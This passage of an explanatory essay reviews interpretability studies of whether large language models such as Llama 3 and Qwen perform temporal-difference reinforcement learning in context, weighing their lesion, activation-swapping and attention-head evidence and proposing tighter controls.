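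The lesions are much stronger evidence than the correlations, because they show that the features matter to the model's choices. The control lesions also rule out that passing the activations through an SAE did the damage. But a weakly correlated feature may also be rarely active, and setting such a feature to zero changes almost nothing. A better control feature would be as active as the one it is compared with, and setting it to zero would change the residual stream by the same amount. The paper doesn't report matching the features in this way.

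Even with a well-matched control, a feature that counts past moves or tracks how settled the agent's route has become could correlate with the TD error. Removing that feature would make a copying model worse at predicting moves.

To check whether a lesion specifically affects the use of reward, the experimenter can apply it to two prompts with identical actions, one with the true rewards and a control with different rewards. Suppose that before the lesion, the log probability of the agent's move is −0.3 with the true rewards and −0.8 with the control, a reward effect of 0.5 nats. If the lesion lowers these figures to −0.7 and −1.2, predictions are worse but the reward effect is still 0.5 nats, so the lesion has damaged something other than the use of reward. If the figures become −0.7 and −0.8, the reward effect has fallen to 0.1 nats, as expected if the lesioned feature carries information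 about reward.

Testing the same lesion on a task that requires only copying, such as continuing a repeated sequence of random words, would also help. Demircan and colleagues don't report this test. They lesioned a feature in the graph task, where Llama predicted a random walk without rewards, but it was a different feature, from a separately trained SAE. Llama's accuracy fell from 24.3 to 18.9 per cent. The highest possible accuracy was 25 per cent, because each node has four neighbours, and guessing among all fifteen nodes would give 6.7 per cent. The lesion therefore removed about 31 per cent of Llama's advantage over guessing.

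Demircan and colleagues interpret this as evidence that Llama also uses TD learning to learn the structure of the graph. TD learning can estimate how often a walk will visit each node in the near future, even when there is no reward. The features correlated much more strongly with the TD errors for those estimates (r = 0.60) than with a measure of surprise (r = 0.18). The interpretation is plausible, but it makes the grid-world result more ambiguous, because if TD-like features help predict a walk that has no rewards, they could also help predict where an agent will go next without using its rewards.

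After the lesions in the Two-Step Task and the grid world, features in later blocks correlated less with Q-values and TD errors. This fits the idea that Llama computes an error and uses it to update a value. However, Demircan and colleagues compare these correlations only with those in the intact model, not with those after a control lesion, and any large disturbance might have lowered them.

### The same features in other models

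Demircan and colleagues found similar correlations in Gemma-2-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B but reported no lesion results for either. The grid-world results closely matched Llama's. In the Two-Step Task, both models performed worse than Llama, yet their features correlated with values and TD errors about as well as Llama's.

This makes it less likely that the features are specific to Llama. It also suggests that a high correlation is a poor indicator of how well a model learns from reward. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 would be a good test, because it performed roughly at chance in the Two-Step Task. If its features matched TD errors just as closely, the correlation in the larger model would be weak evidence of learning. The paper reports no feature correlations for the smaller model.

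### Swapping activations between two prompts

Swapping activations tests more directly whether a feature carries information about reward. The experimenter runs the model on a prompt with true rewards and on an identical-action control, and saves the feature's activity at every token. The experimenter then reruns the true prompt, replacing the feature's activity with the values from the control. Information about the actions alone should be the same in both prompts.

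The share of the reward effect that the swap transfers is:

(log P with true rewards − log P after the swap) / (log P with true rewards − log P with control rewards)

In the example with four choices between A and B, the value learner gave A a probability of 0.905 with the true rewards and 0.095 with the control. If swapping one feature lowered the probability from 0.905 to 0.3, it would transfer about 49 per cent of the reward effect, measured in log probability, while swapping a feature that only counted actions would transfer none of it.

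The two prompts need to line up token by token. Sign-swapped or wrong-but-consistent rewards are better than random ones because random rewards change how much of the text repeats. Another advantage of swapping activity over a lesion is that it gives the feature a value it had at that point in a similar prompt, whereas zero may be far outside the feature's normal range.

| Check | Explanation it tests | Do Demircan and colleagues report it? |
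|---|---|---|
| Held-out runs | The feature matched partly by luck | Only for identifying connecting nodes in the graph |
| Partial correlation given cell and step | The feature tracks place or time | No |
| Same lesion on a reward-free copying task | The lesion damages copying | No, but they lesioned another feature in the graph task |
| Swapping activations between prompts | The feature carries no information about reward | No |

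Demircan and colleagues leave to future work a related method called path patching, which traces how information moves between parts of a network. They also ask whether the TD-like features could come from induction heads, which copy repeated text.

### Attention heads that follow scores

Song and colleagues used paired prompts to look for attention heads that respond to reward. They gave Qwen3-32B five earlier attempts at each of 100 creative-writing tasks. In one prompt, they randomly labelled each attempt with a reward of 1 or 10, and in the baseline prompt, they labelled every attempt with 1. They measured each head's attention to each attempt, subtracted its attention in the baseline, and correlated the difference with the reward.

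Of the 2,048 heads in the last 32 layers, 597 had a statistically significant correlation between attention and reward, compared with about 102 expected by chance. Attention rose with reward in 249 and fell in 348. Both prompts contained the same attempts, so the quality or position of the writing can't explain these differences. None of the correlations in the SAE study were as well controlled.

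But the effects may be small. With 500 observations per head, a correlation of 0.09 is significant, though it explains less than 1 per cent of the variation. The baseline also has a confound. An attempt labelled 1 has the same label in both prompts but an attempt labelled 10 does not, so a head could respond to the unusual number without treating it as a better score. A second baseline in which every reward is 10 would help, as would a version whose instructions say that lower scores are better.

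Song and colleagues conclude that the model actively processes the reward signal. That seems fair if it means the reward numbers affect where the model attends. The researchers didn't disable the attention heads, so the experiment doesn't show whether this attention improves the next answer.

### Neurons that predict success

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for value and TD-error signals in models as they solved problems, mostly in mathematics. Here the value is the chance that the model will reach the right answer, which they estimated by having the model finish the solution several times from the same point. The TD error is the change in that chance after each paragraph of reasoning. The prompts contain no rewards, so these signals could exist in a model that can't learn from a log of rewards.

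Researchers trained small networks, called probes, to predict the chance of success and TD errors from the model's activations. The probes kept most of their accuracy when they used less than 1 per cent of the activations. The researchers call the neurons that predict success "value neurons" and those that predict TD errors "dopamine neurons", after the brain cells that respond to unexpected rewards. The match with TD errors was modest. In a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen-2.5, the average rank correlation was at most 0.28, even though the researchers excluded paragraphs where the chance of success changed little.

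The lesions have more controls than those of Demircan and colleagues. Setting 1 per cent of the activations in one early layer to zero had these effects on the same Qwen model's accuracy on a set of maths problems, averaged over four layers tested separately:

| Activations set to zero | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 75.2% |
| Value neurons | 20.3% |
| Random choice | 74.6% |
| Chosen by a probe for the next token | 76.4% |
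| Chosen by Wanda, a method for finding important activations | 65.8% |

Xu and colleagues also tested whether the lesion damaged other abilities. The lesion in one layer lowered maths accuracy by 38 points but changed accuracy on two sets of factual questions by less than 4 points. They suggest that the neurons may be specific to reward.

Length could also explain the difference. Suppose a lesion adds a 0.2 per cent chance of a fatal mistake at each token. An answer of 5 tokens would avoid such a mistake 99 per cent of the time, but a solution of 300 tokens would avoid one 55 per cent of the time. A long copying task would therefore be a better comparison than short factual questions. Xu and colleagues call their lesion evidence preliminary, partly because the chosen neurons may overlap with those that have unusually large activations.

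### Transformers trained to do TD learning

Other researchers have shown that a transformer can carry out TD learning without changing its weights. Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, used a simplified design called linear attention, which omits the step that turns attention scores into proportions. Each item in the prompt contains numbers describing a state, the discounted description of the next state, and the reward. Suitable weights make each layer perform one update over the whole prompt:

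w ← w + (α/n) Σ [r + γw·φ(s′) − w·φ(s)] φ(s)

Here φ(s) describes a state, w·φ(s) is its estimated value, and n is the number of moves in the prompt. The term in square brackets is the TD error. The transformer represents the vector of current estimates, w, in its activations, so its trained weights stay fixed.

In the house log, the hall gained value only on the second pass, after the first pass had raised the study's value. This kind of transformer would need two layers to raise the hall's value and a third to carry that value to the pantry.

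Wang and colleagues then trained such transformers on randomly generated tasks and found that the learned weights perform temporal-difference (TD) updates. The transformers had to estimate values well, but training did not require them to use any particular method. However, the researchers trained them with TD learning, and their proof covers only a single layer. The proof shows that weights of the right form can keep that form during training, but not that training will always find them.

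Liang and Lai (2026), in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, extended this from estimating values to improving a policy. They showed that one linear-attention block can perform a SARSA update, which resembles a Q-learning update but uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next. The block can also perform an actor-critic update, which adjusts a policy and a value estimate together. They proved that training can reach the right weights if it starts close enough to them, but they trained the block explicitly to reproduce these updates.

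These results remove the objection that TD learning is too complicated for a transformer's forward pass, but they don't show that Llama does it. Llama learned to predict text, and it has to extract the states and rewards from sentences rather than receiving them in a convenient format. Wang and colleagues treat in-context learning in language models as a separate area of research, partly because the training is so different.

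The layer-by-layer construction suggests a test for Llama. If Llama spreads value backwards one step at a time, the values of states near a reward should appear in earlier blocks than those of more distant states. Demircan and colleagues found that value-like features develop gradually through the blocks, but they don't separate the results by distance from the goal. A model that searches a map step by step might produce the same order, so the test would still need prompts with the same actions and different rewards.
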